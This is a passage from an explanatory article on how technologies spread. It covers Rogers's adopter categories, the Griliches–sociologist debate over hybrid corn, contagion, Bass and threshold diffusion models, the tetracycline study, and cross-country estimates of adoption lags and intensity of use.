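| Late majority | Up to 1 after | 34.1% | 34% | 1936.7 to 1939.7 |
| Laggards | More than 1 after | 15.9% | 16% | After 1939.7 |

Rogers therefore set the percentages by definition. No survey could find that innovators made up 5% of adopters, because Rogers counts only the first 2.5% as innovators. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, object that Rogers gives no reason why the groups should be the same size for every product. They see some mathematical basis for the cuts at one standard deviation, where the bell curve is steepest. The cut at two standard deviations has no such basis, and Rogers makes it only on the early side.

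Real adoption dates don't always follow a normal curve either. The curve in the table implies that about 7% of the Iowa farmers, or 19 of the 259, would still have been without hybrids in 1941, but only two were.

The categories are also shares of everyone who eventually adopts, so researchers cannot assign people to them reliably until they know the ceiling. If a product will level off at 40% of households, its innovators are the first 1% of households and its early majority begins at 6.4%. A company that has reached 10% of households and says it is still selling to early adopters is assuming a ceiling of at least 62.5%.

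Researchers can discover how people in the different groups differ. Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues describe innovators as wealthier, better educated and more willing to borrow than late adopters, with more contacts outside their own community. The anthropologist Frank Cancian questioned the link with wealth, arguing that people in the upper middle of the scale could be more cautious than those just below them. *Agricultural Innovation*, an encyclopedia article, reports that later analyses pooling many studies supported a steady link between higher status and earlier adoption.

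### Is there a chasm?

Geoffrey Moore, a business consultant, made the categories famous in the technology industry with *Crossing the Chasm* (1991). He argued that many high-tech products stall between the early adopters and the early majority. Early adopters will buy an unfinished product for its potential, but the early majority want a complete one and recommendations from buyers like themselves, so the early adopters' enthusiasm does little to persuade them.

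Rogers disagreed. High Tech Strategies' *Chasm Crossing Confusion* quotes him as writing that past research "shows no support for this claim". He saw willingness to adopt as a continuous scale without sharp breaks. The way he constructed the categories partly supports him, because a line drawn at one standard deviation is not by itself evidence that people on either side of it behave differently.

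Sales figures provide a better test. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, found that sales of between a third and a half of the consumer electronics products they examined peaked early, slumped markedly, then rose above the first peak. This fits Moore's account of two groups of buyers who communicate poorly with each other, but a recession or a disappointing early model could cause the same pattern. Many successful products in the study had no such slump, so a chasm is at most a risk for some products.

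### Profit or people?

Griliches had attributed regional differences in adoption speed mostly to profit. Several rural sociologists thought this left out the social influences they had been documenting. Brandner and Straus replied in 1959 with a study of hybrid sorghum in Kansas. They argued that the crop's "congruence" with hybrid corn, which many farmers already knew, explained its spread better than profitability did. In 1961 Havens and Rogers used the term "interaction effect" for adopters' influence on people who had not yet adopted, and argued that this was the main force behind adoption.

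Griliches answered both papers in the journal *Rural Sociology*, calling the choice between congruence and profitability "a false dichotomy" and saying the same of the choice between profitability and interaction. He reasoned that an economic account could include much of what the sociologists had measured by allowing for differences in what farmers knew and how much risk they would accept. In his 1960 article in *Science*, he accepted that personality, education and social surroundings could explain which individuals adopted first, but not why some areas adopted faster than others.

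Both sides can be right because they compared different things. Suppose that in each of two regions, half the farmers are bold and adopt hybrids two years before the region's average date, and the cautious half adopt two years after it. The average date is 1937 in one region, where hybrids are very profitable, and 1945 in the other, where they are less so. Comparing the regions shows an eight-year gap, which must come from profit because both have the same mix of people. Interviewing farmers in only one region shows a four-year gap between the bold and the cautious, which must come from personality because they all have the same profit to gain. Griliches's study resembled the regional comparison, and Ryan and Gross's resembled the interviews.

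The evidence is less clear than the example. Early adopters in Iowa had larger farms, so they had more to gain from switching, and profit may explain part of what looks like the effect of personality. Griliches tested an index of living standards, which does not measure how often farmers talked to one another. His regressions therefore cannot rule out interaction between farmers as one reason adoption rose faster in some areas.

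Social differences between places do not always cancel out either. Rogers and Lawrence Kincaid studied 24 Korean villages in which the government had promoted the same range of contraceptives for ten years. In one village, 51% of couples had adopted the intrauterine device and only one couple had chosen vasectomy. In another, 23% had chosen vasectomy, and in a third, every couple that used family planning used the pill. Rogers attributes the differences to village norms. Local health workers favouring different methods could also explain them, but differences in profit probably don't.

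Griliches also predicted that where people seemed to pass up a profitable innovation, closer study would show that it was less profitable than it looked. Sutch's later calculations for the early 1930s support this for hybrid corn. But the general claim is hard to disprove, because a researcher can explain almost any delay by lowering the profit estimate afterwards.

### What Rogers conceded

Critics accused diffusion researchers of assuming that everyone ought to adopt the innovations they studied. Rogers (1983), in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, largely agreed and called this "pro-innovation bias". He traced it partly to hybrid corn, which he thought had been unusually profitable, and partly to funding from organisations that promoted innovations. Researchers also found successes easier to study, because failed products have few users to interview.

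His most serious example is the promotion of powdered baby milk in poor countries. Many families could not afford enough powder and had no clean water to mix it with, so bottle feeding contributed to widespread and often fatal diarrhoea. Counting adopters alone would have made the promotion look like a success. Rogers recommended that researchers study failed innovations as well as successful ones, and recognise that rejecting an innovation may be sensible.

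Another weakness was that the research relied on memory. Some of the Iowa farmers had to recall events from more than ten years earlier, and people who later came to like the seed may have misremembered when and why they chose it. Rogers acknowledged this problem. To counter pro-innovation bias, he suggested, among other remedies, interviewing people several times while an innovation is still spreading, which would also reduce the reliance on memory. When he tried this, the agency promoting the innovation used his early results to change its campaign, which altered the process he was trying to observe.

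Surveys that only counted adopters could miss important differences in how people used an innovation. During his doctoral research in 1954, Rogers listened to a farmer describe his unusual ways of using a weedkiller, then just ticked "adopter". He later introduced the term "re-invention" for the changes that users make to an innovation.

Rogers also criticised researchers for blaming late adopters for being late. The word "laggard" encourages this blame, though he kept it as a category in the 2003 edition. The bulletin he helped to write portrays laggards as suspicious of science and prone to planting by the phases of the moon. In 1983 he argued that many late adopters had small farms and little money, and that some had been "extremely rational" to refuse innovations designed for larger operations. Advisers who expected them to refuse stopped visiting them, which made them even less likely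 to adopt. He urged researchers to study the organisations that develop and promote innovations as well as the people who refuse them.

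## Why does adoption follow an S-shaped curve?

Griliches fitted S-shaped curves to the adoption of hybrid corn but didn't explain why adoption should follow one. The rural sociologists who stressed contact between farmers had no equation for its effect. Later researchers turned both lines of thought into formal models. In contagion models, people adopt because they learn from or imitate earlier adopters. In threshold models, each user adopts once the technology becomes worthwhile for them, regardless of what their neighbours do. Both kinds of model can produce an S-shaped curve, and sometimes they produce exactly the same one.

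If people hold back because they know too little about a technology, demonstrations and publicity should speed up its spread, but if it would cost them more than it saved, a lower price will help much more. Depending on the model, a steep adoption curve could mean that people are learning about the technology quickly or only that its price is falling quickly.

### Spread by contact

The simplest contagion model assumes that a new technology spreads like an infection. Suppose there are 1,000 farmers, and each one who doesn't use a new seed talks to one other farmer a year, chosen at random. Half of the non-users who talk to a user then adopt the seed. If 100 farmers use it, each of the 900 non-users has about a 10% chance of talking to a user, so about 90 do and 45 adopt. When 500 farmers use it, about 250 of the 500 non-users talk to a user and 125 adopt. When 900 use it, about 90% of non-users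 talk to a user, but only 100 non-users remain, so about 45 adopt.

In general, if a share P of the population has adopted, a share 1 − P has not, and each of those people has a chance P of meeting a user. With n as the rate at which such meetings lead to adoption, adoption grows at

dP/dt = nP(1 − P)

To find the curve, divide both sides by P(1 − P) and multiply by dt. The left side splits into two simple fractions:

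dP/P + dP/(1 − P) = n dt

Integrating gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + nt

which is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a slope of n. On this account the slope that Griliches estimated measures how readily contact turns non-users into users.

David objects that people in this model only wait for news to reach them. A farmer who stood to gain a lot would presumably go looking for information, and a seed company would pay to spread it. The model also assumes that the technology is better for everyone from the first day, so ignorance is the only reason not to have it. And because people can learn of the technology only from those who already have it, growth is zero when P is zero, so the equation cannot explain the first adopter.

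### Mansfield's twelve innovations

In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield tested a model of this kind on twelve innovations in the American coal mining, steel, railway and brewing industries. The innovations included the continuous mining machine and the continuous wide strip mill, which rolls steel into long sheets. Most were expensive equipment. Griliches had used government statistics, but Mansfield had to collect his data from the major firms in each industry.

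Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, describes Mansfield's two-stage method. Mansfield looked at the share of firms without an innovation that adopted it in the next period. He assumed that this share depended on how many firms already had the innovation, how profitable it was, how large an investment it required and some other factors. He didn't know the exact form of the relationship, so he approximated it with a polynomial and dropped the terms of third order and above. The logistic shape of the resulting curve therefore came partly from this approximation. He fitted the curve to each innovation to obtain its slope.

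In the second stage he tried to explain why the slopes differed. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those requiring a larger investment spread more slowly. Together these two factors accounted for about nine tenths of the variation. The durability of the old equipment, the growth of the industry and the phase of the business cycle added nothing useful to the explanation. The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because twelve innovations are very few for testing so many possible causes. But Griliches had found a similar effect of profit in corn, a very different industry.

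Diffusion was slow even among large companies with strong reasons to watch their rivals. It took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms to begin using an innovation. In a later survey of the field, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield adds that it generally took more than 10 years for all the major firms to do so.

Firms also often took years to switch fully to a technique after first using it. In a separate study of 30 randomly chosen American railways, Mansfield found that over 70% took more than eight years to replace all their steam engines with diesels, and 10% took more than fourteen. Firms that started late tended to convert faster. They could buy more developed machines and learn from other firms' experience, so this pattern fits contagion, but it fits falling costs equally well.

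### The Bass model

Marketing researchers usually work with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict first purchases of consumer durables, such as televisions. It solves the problem of the first adopter by giving people a reason to buy that doesn't depend on earlier buyers:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and the last bracket, 1 − F, is the share who have not. The first bracket is the rate at which the remaining people adopt. It has a constant part, p, and a part that grows with the number of adopters, qF. If p is zero, the equation becomes the simple contagion model.

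*Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) describes p as the effect of outside influences, such as advertising, and q as the effect of other consumers. Consumers can influence each other without talking. A fax machine becomes more useful as more people own one, and some people buy a product because they want the status its owners have. The equation doesn't require q to represent word of mouth, although Bass and many of his successors interpreted it that way.

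Starting from no adopters at launch, the share at time t is

F = (1 − e^-(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p) e^-(p+q)t)

An earlier pooling of published estimates by Sultan and colleagues suggests typical values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. With these values, adoption starts at a rate of about 3% of eventual buyers a year. The table shows how it proceeds from there.

| Years since launch | Share of eventual adopters | New adoptions, yearly rate | Part of new adoptions due to q |
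|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 5.7% | 52% |
| 4 | 23% | 9.1% | 75% |
| 6 | 44% | 11.0% | 85% |
| 8 | 65% | 9.7% | 89% |
| 10 | 81% | 6.3% | 91% |
| 12 | 91% | 3.4% | 92% |

New adoptions peak slightly after year 6. The growth rate, (p + qF)(1 − F), is a parabola in F that reaches zero at F = 1 and at F = −p/q, so its highest point lies halfway between them:

F = (1 − p/q) / 2 = (1 − 0.079) / 2 ≈ 46%

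Adoption reaches that level at

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = 2.54 / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

Over the whole life of the product, the p term accounts for about 21% of adoptions and the q term for 79%. This would mean that about four in five buyers bought because of other buyers, but only if q really measures influence between people.

Although p is small, it also has a substantial effect on when adoption peaks. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, collected 293 pairs of published estimates, with a median p of 0.012 and a median q of 0.42. A product with these values takes 8.2 years to reach its peak, two years longer than the product in the table, even though its q is higher. Because p is low, few people buy early on, and the q term, which depends on the number of earlier buyers, stays small for longer.

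### An S-curve without imitation

David's work on the subject began with the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain and saved harvest labour. Cyrus McCormick designed his in 1834, but farmers in the American Midwest adopted it gradually over the following decades. David argued in 1966 that many farms were too small for a reaper to pay for itself. The usual explanation had been that news of the machine spread slowly.

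A reaper cost the same to own whether it cut 20 acres or 100. As a hypothetical example, a reaper that cost $20 a year and saved 50 cents an acre in wages would pay for itself only on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. Below that cut-off, hiring labourers was cheaper. The cut-off fell because wages rose relative to the cost of the machine and McCormick patented a significantly better design in 1845. This made the reaper worthwhile for medium-sized farms and then for smaller ones.

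Whether this process produces an S-shaped curve depends on how many farms the cut-off passes each year. Many populations have a few very large firms, many mid-sized ones and a few very small ones. A steadily falling cut-off therefore passes only a few firms at first, many as it moves through the middle of the distribution, and few again at the end.

For one particular distribution of sizes, the result is exactly logistic. Suppose the median farm has 40 acres of grain, and the ratio of farms above any size z to farms below it is (40/z)^γ. Statisticians call this a log-logistic distribution, and it is bell-shaped when sizes are on a logarithmic scale. The larger γ is, the more alike the farms are. If the cut-off starts at 120 acres and falls at a continuous rate λ, it stands at 120e^-λt after t years. All farms above the cut-off adopt and none below it do, so the ratio of adopters to non-adopters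 satisfies

ln(P / (1 − P)) = γ ln(40/120) + γλt

This is a logistic curve with slope γλ. With γ at 4 and λ at 10% a year, the slope is 0.4.

| Year | Cut-off | Farms with a reaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 acres | 1% |
| 5 | 73 acres | 8% |
| 10 | 44 acres | 40% |
| 15 | 27 acres | 83% |
| 20 | 16 acres | 97% |

In this example, every farmer, with or without a reaper, makes the cheapest choice at current prices each year, which is why David calls the path a "moving equilibrium". No farmer imitates another or lacks information. Yet a contagion model with n = 0.4 and the same starting share would give the same percentages in every row.

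In the threshold model, the slope is instead the product of how fast the cut-off falls and how alike the users are. David points out that it does not measure how profitable the technology is. A more profitable reaper would have a lower cut-off from the start, which would move the curve earlier without making it steeper. So the simplest threshold model does not explain Griliches and Mansfield's finding that more profitable innovations spread faster. That pattern could still arise if profitable innovations attract more engineers and competing suppliers, whose work lowers the cut-off faster.

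In this model, adoption can speed up without consumers becoming more open to new things. If the price of a modern electronic product falls by 20% a year and the price of an older machine fell by 5% a year, the newer product's adoption curve will be four times as steep.

A threshold model also depends on assumptions. Farmers must be unable to share or hire a reaper easily, since otherwise a small farm could pay for just the few days it needed one. The cut-off must also keep falling, which may not happen if makers of the old technology improve it. Metcalfe notes that they often do when a rival appears, as shipbuilders did with sailing ships in the age of steam. Finally, farmers must have full information, but the Iowa farmers whom Ryan and Gross interviewed planted small trial plots because they were unsure.

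### Waiting for a better machine

In the basic model a firm buys as soon as a machine pays. With Trond Olsen, David later added buyers who look ahead. In their model a firm compares what it would gain by using the machine for one more year with what it would save by waiting. Waiting saves the interest on the purchase price, and also any fall in the price over the year. The firm should buy only when

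yearly benefit ≥ interest rate × price + expected yearly fall in price

Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and never wears out, and the interest rate is 5%. A firm that expects the price to stay the same should buy the machine once it is worth $50 a year. If the firm expects the price to fall by $100 over the next year, the machine has to be worth $150 in that year to justify buying now. A firm may therefore delay buying a machine that would already make it money, and an observer could easily assume, wrongly, that the firm doesn't know enough about the machine.

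Prices often fall because suppliers learn from making the machine, and they learn faster when they sell more. Each purchase then makes the machine cheaper for firms that have not yet bought one. As with contagion, early adoption leads to later adoption, but here it does so by lowering the price. If everyone expects rapid improvement and waits for it, however, suppliers sell little, learn little and improve the machine slowly.

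### When early adopters spoil the market

Early adoption can also make a technology less attractive to everyone else. Suppose a new machine lets factories make cloth more cheaply. The first factories to install it expand their output, which pushes down the price of cloth. A factory that adopts the machine later would sell its extra cloth for less, so it would gain less than the first factories did. In models of this kind, adoption stops when the next firm would no longer profit from adopting, even if all firms are identical, and resumes when the machine becomes cheaper.

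An S-curve can arise without contagion, thresholds or any firm changing its methods, if firms that use the new technique grow faster than the others. David describes a competitive industry in which firms with a new, cheaper technique make higher profits and invest all of them in more capacity. If their capacity grows by 20% a year and the other firms' capacity by 5%, the ratio of new to old capacity rises by about 14% a year. The new technique's share of output then follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.13 and takes 33 years to go from 10% to 90%.

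Supply may also limit how fast a technology spreads. If every airline wanted a new jet on the day it appeared, the adoption curve would follow the manufacturer's deliveries. Mansfield cites the Boeing 707 as a case where production limits slowed diffusion.

### Can the shape of the curve reveal the cause?

A good fit to a logistic or Bass curve does not show which mechanism produced the curve. Van den Bulte and Stremersch demonstrated this with two imaginary populations in which each person buys a product once its price falls below the most they are willing to pay. The price starts at 45 and falls by about 10% a year. Nobody influences anyone else, so q should be zero if it measures social influence. But when the researchers fitted the Bass model to the resulting curves, q was 20 times as large as p in one population and 6 times as large in the other. Kandler and Steele, who studied the spread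 of modern technologies, likewise found that typical adoption data may be consistent with either social learning or differences in thresholds.

Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, looked for evidence in how adoption accelerates, comparing three ways in which people might affect one another. Under contagion, people adopt after contact with an adopter; under social influence, once enough of their group has adopted; and under social learning, once they have seen enough evidence from earlier adopters that the innovation is worth having. Each leaves what Young calls a "footprint" on the curve, even when people differ in ways the researcher cannot observe.

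The footprint of contagion follows from the equation for random meetings. If everyone is equally easy to convince, growth divided by P(1 − P) always equals n. If some people are easier to convince than others, they tend to adopt first, so the average n among the remaining non-users falls. The ratio can therefore stay level or fall, but it cannot rise. Growth must also start to slow by the time half the eventual adopters have adopted.

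Social influence can make adoption grow by a larger proportion at each step, which contagion at a constant rate cannot do. Suppose that two of 100 farmers adopt without prompting. Two more will adopt once 2% of farmers have, eight more once 4% have, and another 68 once 12% have. The total goes from 2 to 4 to 12 to 80, so it doubles, then triples, then rises more than sixfold. Social learning can also speed up growth in this way if many sceptics find the evidence sufficient at about the same time.

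Young illustrated the approach with hybrid corn. Since growth divided by P(1 − P) is the same as the yearly increase in ln(P / (1 − P)), Rogers's figures for the Iowa farmers (10% in 1933, 40% in 1936 and all but two of 259 by 1941) are enough for a rough test:

| Period | ln(P / (1 − P)) at start | At end | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 to 1936 | −2.20 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| 1936 to 1941 | −0.41 | 4.86 | 1.05 |

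Contagion at a constant rate can't produce this rise, which counts against the simplest contagion model but doesn't establish that farmers were learning from each other's results. The test assumes that conditions stayed the same, but the recovery in corn prices, the 1936 drought and better hybrids could each have made farmers easier to convince. Falling costs could produce the same pattern without any social influence. The choice of data also matters. In the government's acreage figures for Iowa, ln(P / (1 − P)) rose by an average of 0.99 a year between 1935 and 1940. Griliches's logistic curve fitted these figures well, but he had left out the earliest years, when an unusual acceleration would be easiest to see.

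Young says the method can show which mechanisms are more plausible when a researcher has only totals, but it is "certainly no substitute" for good data on individuals.

### Doctors and tetracycline

The best-known study with data on individuals concerns tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in the United States in 1953. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel interviewed doctors in four Illinois cities. They asked each one which colleagues he turned to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially, so unlike Ryan and Gross, they could map who was connected to whom. They also used pharmacies' prescription records, rather than the doctors' memories, to find out when each of 125 doctors first prescribed the drug over 17 months.

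Doctors whom many colleagues named began prescribing tetracycline earlier than isolated doctors. Adoption among the well-connected doctors sped up over time, as if each new prescriber were persuading others, while isolated doctors adopted at a more even rate. Coleman and his colleagues published the full results in *Medical Innovation* in 1966, and the study became standard evidence for contagion. Young's *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* still uses it as the classic example of an innovation that spread through professional contacts.

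Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data in 2001, suspecting that the earlier research had overlooked drug companies' heavy promotion of tetracycline. A doctor in the tenth month had more colleagues who prescribed the drug than in the second month, but had also seen more advertising for it. If an analysis includes only colleagues, the effect of advertising will look like the effect of colleagues. Van den Bulte and Lilien collected data on advertising in medical journals and added it to the original records. Once they controlled for marketing, the effect of colleagues disappeared.

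They also questioned whether doctors needed much advice from colleagues about tetracycline. It was chemically close to antibiotics that doctors already prescribed, so trying it involved little risk. This makes it more believable that the apparent contagion, which generations of students had learned as fact, resulted from a missing variable, but it also limits how far the result applies. Contagion could still matter a lot for an innovation whose value is hard for people to judge on their own.

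### Comparing countries

A single adoption curve cannot separate contagion from differences between buyers, so Van den Bulte and Stremersch compared curves across countries. The shape of the curve should vary with income inequality if thresholds depend on income, and with how much people in each country care about fitting in or about status if contagion is at work.

They collected 293 estimates from 46 publications, covering 52 consumer durables in 28 countries. They measured each curve's shape by the ratio q/p, which is high when a long slow start is followed by a steep rise. They related this ratio to the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality, and to four scores for national culture developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They also recorded whether a product came in competing standards, as video recorders did with VHS and Betamax, because buyers may wait to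 see which standard wins.

They found support for both explanations:

| Factor | Prediction for q/p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income inequality | Higher, if income sets thresholds | Higher |
| Individualism | Lower, if people copy those close to them | Lower, but only weakly significant |
| Acceptance of unequal power | Higher, if people copy for status | Higher |
| Emphasis on material success | Higher, if people copy for status | Higher |
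| Dislike of uncertainty | Higher, if people copy to reduce risk | Lower |
| Competing standards | Higher, if buyers wait for a winner | Higher |

The results for income and culture apply to products without competing standards, and mostly disappeared for products with them. In a country with average scores, q/p was about 22 times as high for products with competing standards as for those without. The result for uncertainty is surprising, since many researchers assume that people imitate mainly to avoid mistakes. Status seems to explain the differences between countries better.

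The evidence on income is weaker than the full analysis suggests. In that analysis, a 10% higher Gini coefficient went with a q/p ratio more than three times as high, but when Van den Bulte and Stremersch left out the culture scores, it went with a ratio only about 30% higher. Unequal countries tend to be less individualistic, so the two effects are hard to separate. In addition, 210 of the 293 estimates came from the United States.

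The prediction that q/p rises with inequality is also less certain than the test requires. Van den Bulte and Stremersch support it with their two imaginary populations, in which the more unequal one has the higher q/p. But that population is also poorer. Its members will pay 12 on average, against 24 in the other. At the launch price of 45, only 0.5% of them buy, compared with 6% of the richer group, and having so few early buyers would itself raise q/p. If both populations would pay 24 on average, 11% of the more unequal one would buy at launch. It would then start less slowly than the other population, and greater inequality would go with a lower q/p. A positive link between inequality and q/p is therefore not a clear sign that income thresholds are at work.

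The estimates of p and q are sensitive to the data used. About two thirds came from sales or production figures, which include replacement purchases. Among the studies that counted adopters, ten more years of data was associated with a q/p ratio 60% to 75% lower. A researcher who fits the model to a new product's first years can therefore find strong signs of contagion that would mostly disappear with later data.

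## Do newer technologies reach countries sooner, and are they used as much?

A technology can be common in one country decades before it reaches another. Economists estimate the adoption lag and the intensity of use for each technology in each country. They find that newer technologies have arrived sooner, especially in poorer countries. But for most of the past two centuries, the gap in intensity between rich and poor countries was larger for newer technologies than for older ones. This pattern may have begun to change, though the evidence comes mainly from mobile networks.

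### Two centuries of national totals

Most of this research uses the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) data set, which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn introduced in *The CHAT Dataset* (2009). It covers more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800, mostly through national totals such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones. The records are incomplete, especially for poor countries. When Fink and colleagues extended part of the data set to study 31 technologies, they had figures on about 30 of them for the average advanced economy but only 12 for the average African one.

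Totals like these often don't follow a logistic curve, partly because they have no fixed ceiling. The number of telephones, for example, can keep growing as people buy second and third ones. Comin and Mestieri summarise a test in which Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito fitted logistic curves to 5,678 combinations of a technology and a country. They excluded 1,291 cases in which the data covered only the late stages of diffusion and 466 in which a better technology had replaced the old one, as happened to sailing ships. The logistic curve fitted poorly in 53% of the remaining 3,921 cases, most often because the ceiling kept rising. In other cases the fitted slope was negative although the technology was not obsolete. Cars per head fell in Tanzania, for example, because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

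### Inferring an arrival date

Few countries recorded when their first telephone or lorry arrived. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred arrival dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. On a logarithmic scale, the curves look much alike across countries, rising steeply at first and then more slowly. A later start shifts the curve to the right, and lower use shifts it down.

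Their model explains the early steepness by treating a technology as a series of improved versions. Each additional version raises productivity a lot when a country has only a few of them, and less when it already has many. Leaving out the terms that adjust for income, the equation is

ln(use) = v + gt + c × ln(t − T)

T is the year the technology arrived, and v sets the height of the curve. Both differ between countries. The other two parameters, g for long-run growth and c for the strength of the early burst, are the same everywhere. Differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of use:

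growth = g + c / (t − T)

Suppose g is 2% a year and c is 1. If use in one country is growing by 12% in 2000, then c / (t − T) must be 10%, so the technology arrived ten years earlier, in 1990. If use in another country is growing by 4%, c / (t − T) is 2% and the technology arrived in 1950. By 2010, growth slows to 7% in the first country but only to 3.7% in the second, so the curve bends more sharply in the country where the technology arrived later. Doubling use in every year would raise v but leave T unchanged, so the method can measure when a technology arrived separately from how much it is used.

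Comin and Hobijn took g and c from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and then found the values of T and v that best fitted the data for every other country. In the 2008 draft of their paper, they dated the invention of steam and motor ships to 1788 and estimated that these ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The Japanese date is doubtful because the fitted curve explains only 14% of the variation in Japan's figures. The equation cannot represent the loss of almost all of Japan's merchant fleet in the Second World War.

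### Shorter lags for newer inventions

Comin and Hobijn applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years. The lags varied widely and were shorter for newer technologies. In the 2008 draft, where the average was 47 years, technologies invented a decade later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average. The pattern was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it began well before computers and post-war globalisation.

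Japan was slow to adopt steamships but adopted 20th-century technologies faster than the average rich country. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but took up later ones about as fast as rich countries. In both cases, adoption lags shortened as incomes grew rapidly. Sub-Saharan Africa received the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the telephone 10 years later, but the most recent technologies in the study only a year or two later.

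Comin and Hobijn also estimated how much of the income gap between countries these lags could explain. In their model, each year of delay lowers income by about 2%, so a country that adopts every technology 30 years after the United States should have about 55% of American income per head. They compared these predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries and concluded that lags account for at least a quarter of the differences. The true share may be higher, because poor countries have few usable estimates for the older, slower technologies, which makes their average lag look too short. But this does not establish that delay made countries poor, since poor countries may adopt late because they cannot afford the technology.

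### Lags converged while use diverged

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated adoption lags and intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world.

Their fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach other countries. For one invented in 1983, the figures are about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from 42 years to about three.

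The gap in intensity of use between Western and non-Western countries, however, is wider for newer technologies. For an invention of 1820, the fitted intensity in non-Western countries is 55% of the Western average. This ratio falls by 0.5% for each later year of invention, reaching 24% for an invention of 1983.

The intensity estimate already allows for a country's income and wages, so an intensity of 50% doesn't mean half as many machines. Intensity also measures productivity within the model, where a 1% rise in intensity raises the output produced with a technology by about 4.6%.

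The gap also did not widen steadily. It was largest for technologies from the decades around 1900, and the newest in the sample fall between these and the oldest. Averaged over all countries, intensity was 83% of the Western level for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, and 75% for steamships. It was only 34% for telephones and 27% for cars, both invented between 1876 and 1885, and between 47% and 55% for personal computers, mobile phones and the internet. Comin and Mestieri found that a straight-line decline in intensity fitted better than a single break around 1860, but the year of invention accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries.

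### From technology gaps to income gaps

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri simulated this divergence using their estimates of how late countries adopt new technologies and how intensively they use them. In their model, the productivity of the best available technology grows slowly until 1765, when James Watt developed his steam engine, and much faster afterwards.

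Faster growth makes the same delay reduce a country's income far more. Before 1765, the best technology raises income by only 0.2% a year, so being 42 years behind lowers a country's income by about 8%. At the modern rate of 2% a year, the same delay lowers it by 57%.

The simulated income gap grows 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap grew 3.9-fold, which is why Comin and Mestieri say that technology accounts for about 75% of the divergence. They then reran the simulation, holding lags, intensity or both at their pre-industrial levels:

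| Assumption | Growth in the income gap by 2000 |
|---|---|
| Lags and intensity both follow their estimated trends | 2.95-fold |
| Neither changes | 2.1-fold |
| Only lags change | Almost none since 1820 |
| Only intensity changes | 3.5-fold |

Late arrival therefore helps explain why incomes diverged in the 19th century, when the West gained from industrial technologies that other countries did not yet have. In the 20th century, shorter adoption lags would have made incomes converge if countries had not diverged in how intensively they used new technologies.

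The simulation assumes that 25 technologies are representative of all the others. It also takes intensity as given, although poor roads, scarce credit or badly designed taxes could reduce both the use of a technology and incomes in general. It shows that differences in technology use are large enough to produce most of the divergence, but Comin and Mestieri leave open what caused those differences. They found no sign that newer technologies need more capital than older ones, and they note that obvious explanations such as geography and institutions have either stayed the same or become more alike across countries.

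### The 2026 estimates

Fink and colleagues applied nearly the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They added solar power, wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. They found an average lag of 41 years, close to the earlier estimates of 45 and 42. Most of the data in all three studies comes from CHAT, so this is not independent confirmation.

For all countries together, Fink and colleagues estimated that

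ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For an invention of 1920, the right-hand side is 4.350 − 1.11 = 3.24, and e^3.24 is about 25.5 years. The lag halves for every 62 years by which an invention is more recent. The table shows what this equation and their separate equations for advanced and developing economies imply, in years:

| Year of invention | All countries | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
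|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 77.5 | 39.4 | 93.5 |
| 1920 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 27.6 |
| 1983 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 12.8 |

The lines for the two groups cross around 1980, but this is just a result of fitting straight lines to the logarithms of the lags, not evidence that developing economies now get new technologies first.

Fink and colleagues split the sample at 1990 and found that lags fell by 0.9% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before then, and by 5.7% for those invented after. However, the later group consists only of 2G, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 8, 7 and 2 years. These are successive generations of one technology, and an operator that already has masts and customers can introduce the next one quickly. The later group also contains only 12 estimates for advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues advise caution in comparing advanced and developing economies.

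They write in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match their results, because the only technologies in the study invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G. It is closer to the average for everything invented since 1950, about 16 years.

### How much of the acceleration is real?

The average lag for a recent technology can look too short because the countries that will adopt it late have not done so yet. Suppose that every technology reaches ten countries, the first after 5 years, the next after 15 and so on up to 95, for an average lag of 50 years. A researcher who looks a century after the invention sees all ten arrivals and calculates the average correctly. One who looks after 20 years sees the first two and gets an average of 10. Comparing an old technology with a new one would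 then suggest that lags had fallen by four fifths when they had not changed. Statisticians call data cut off in this way censored.

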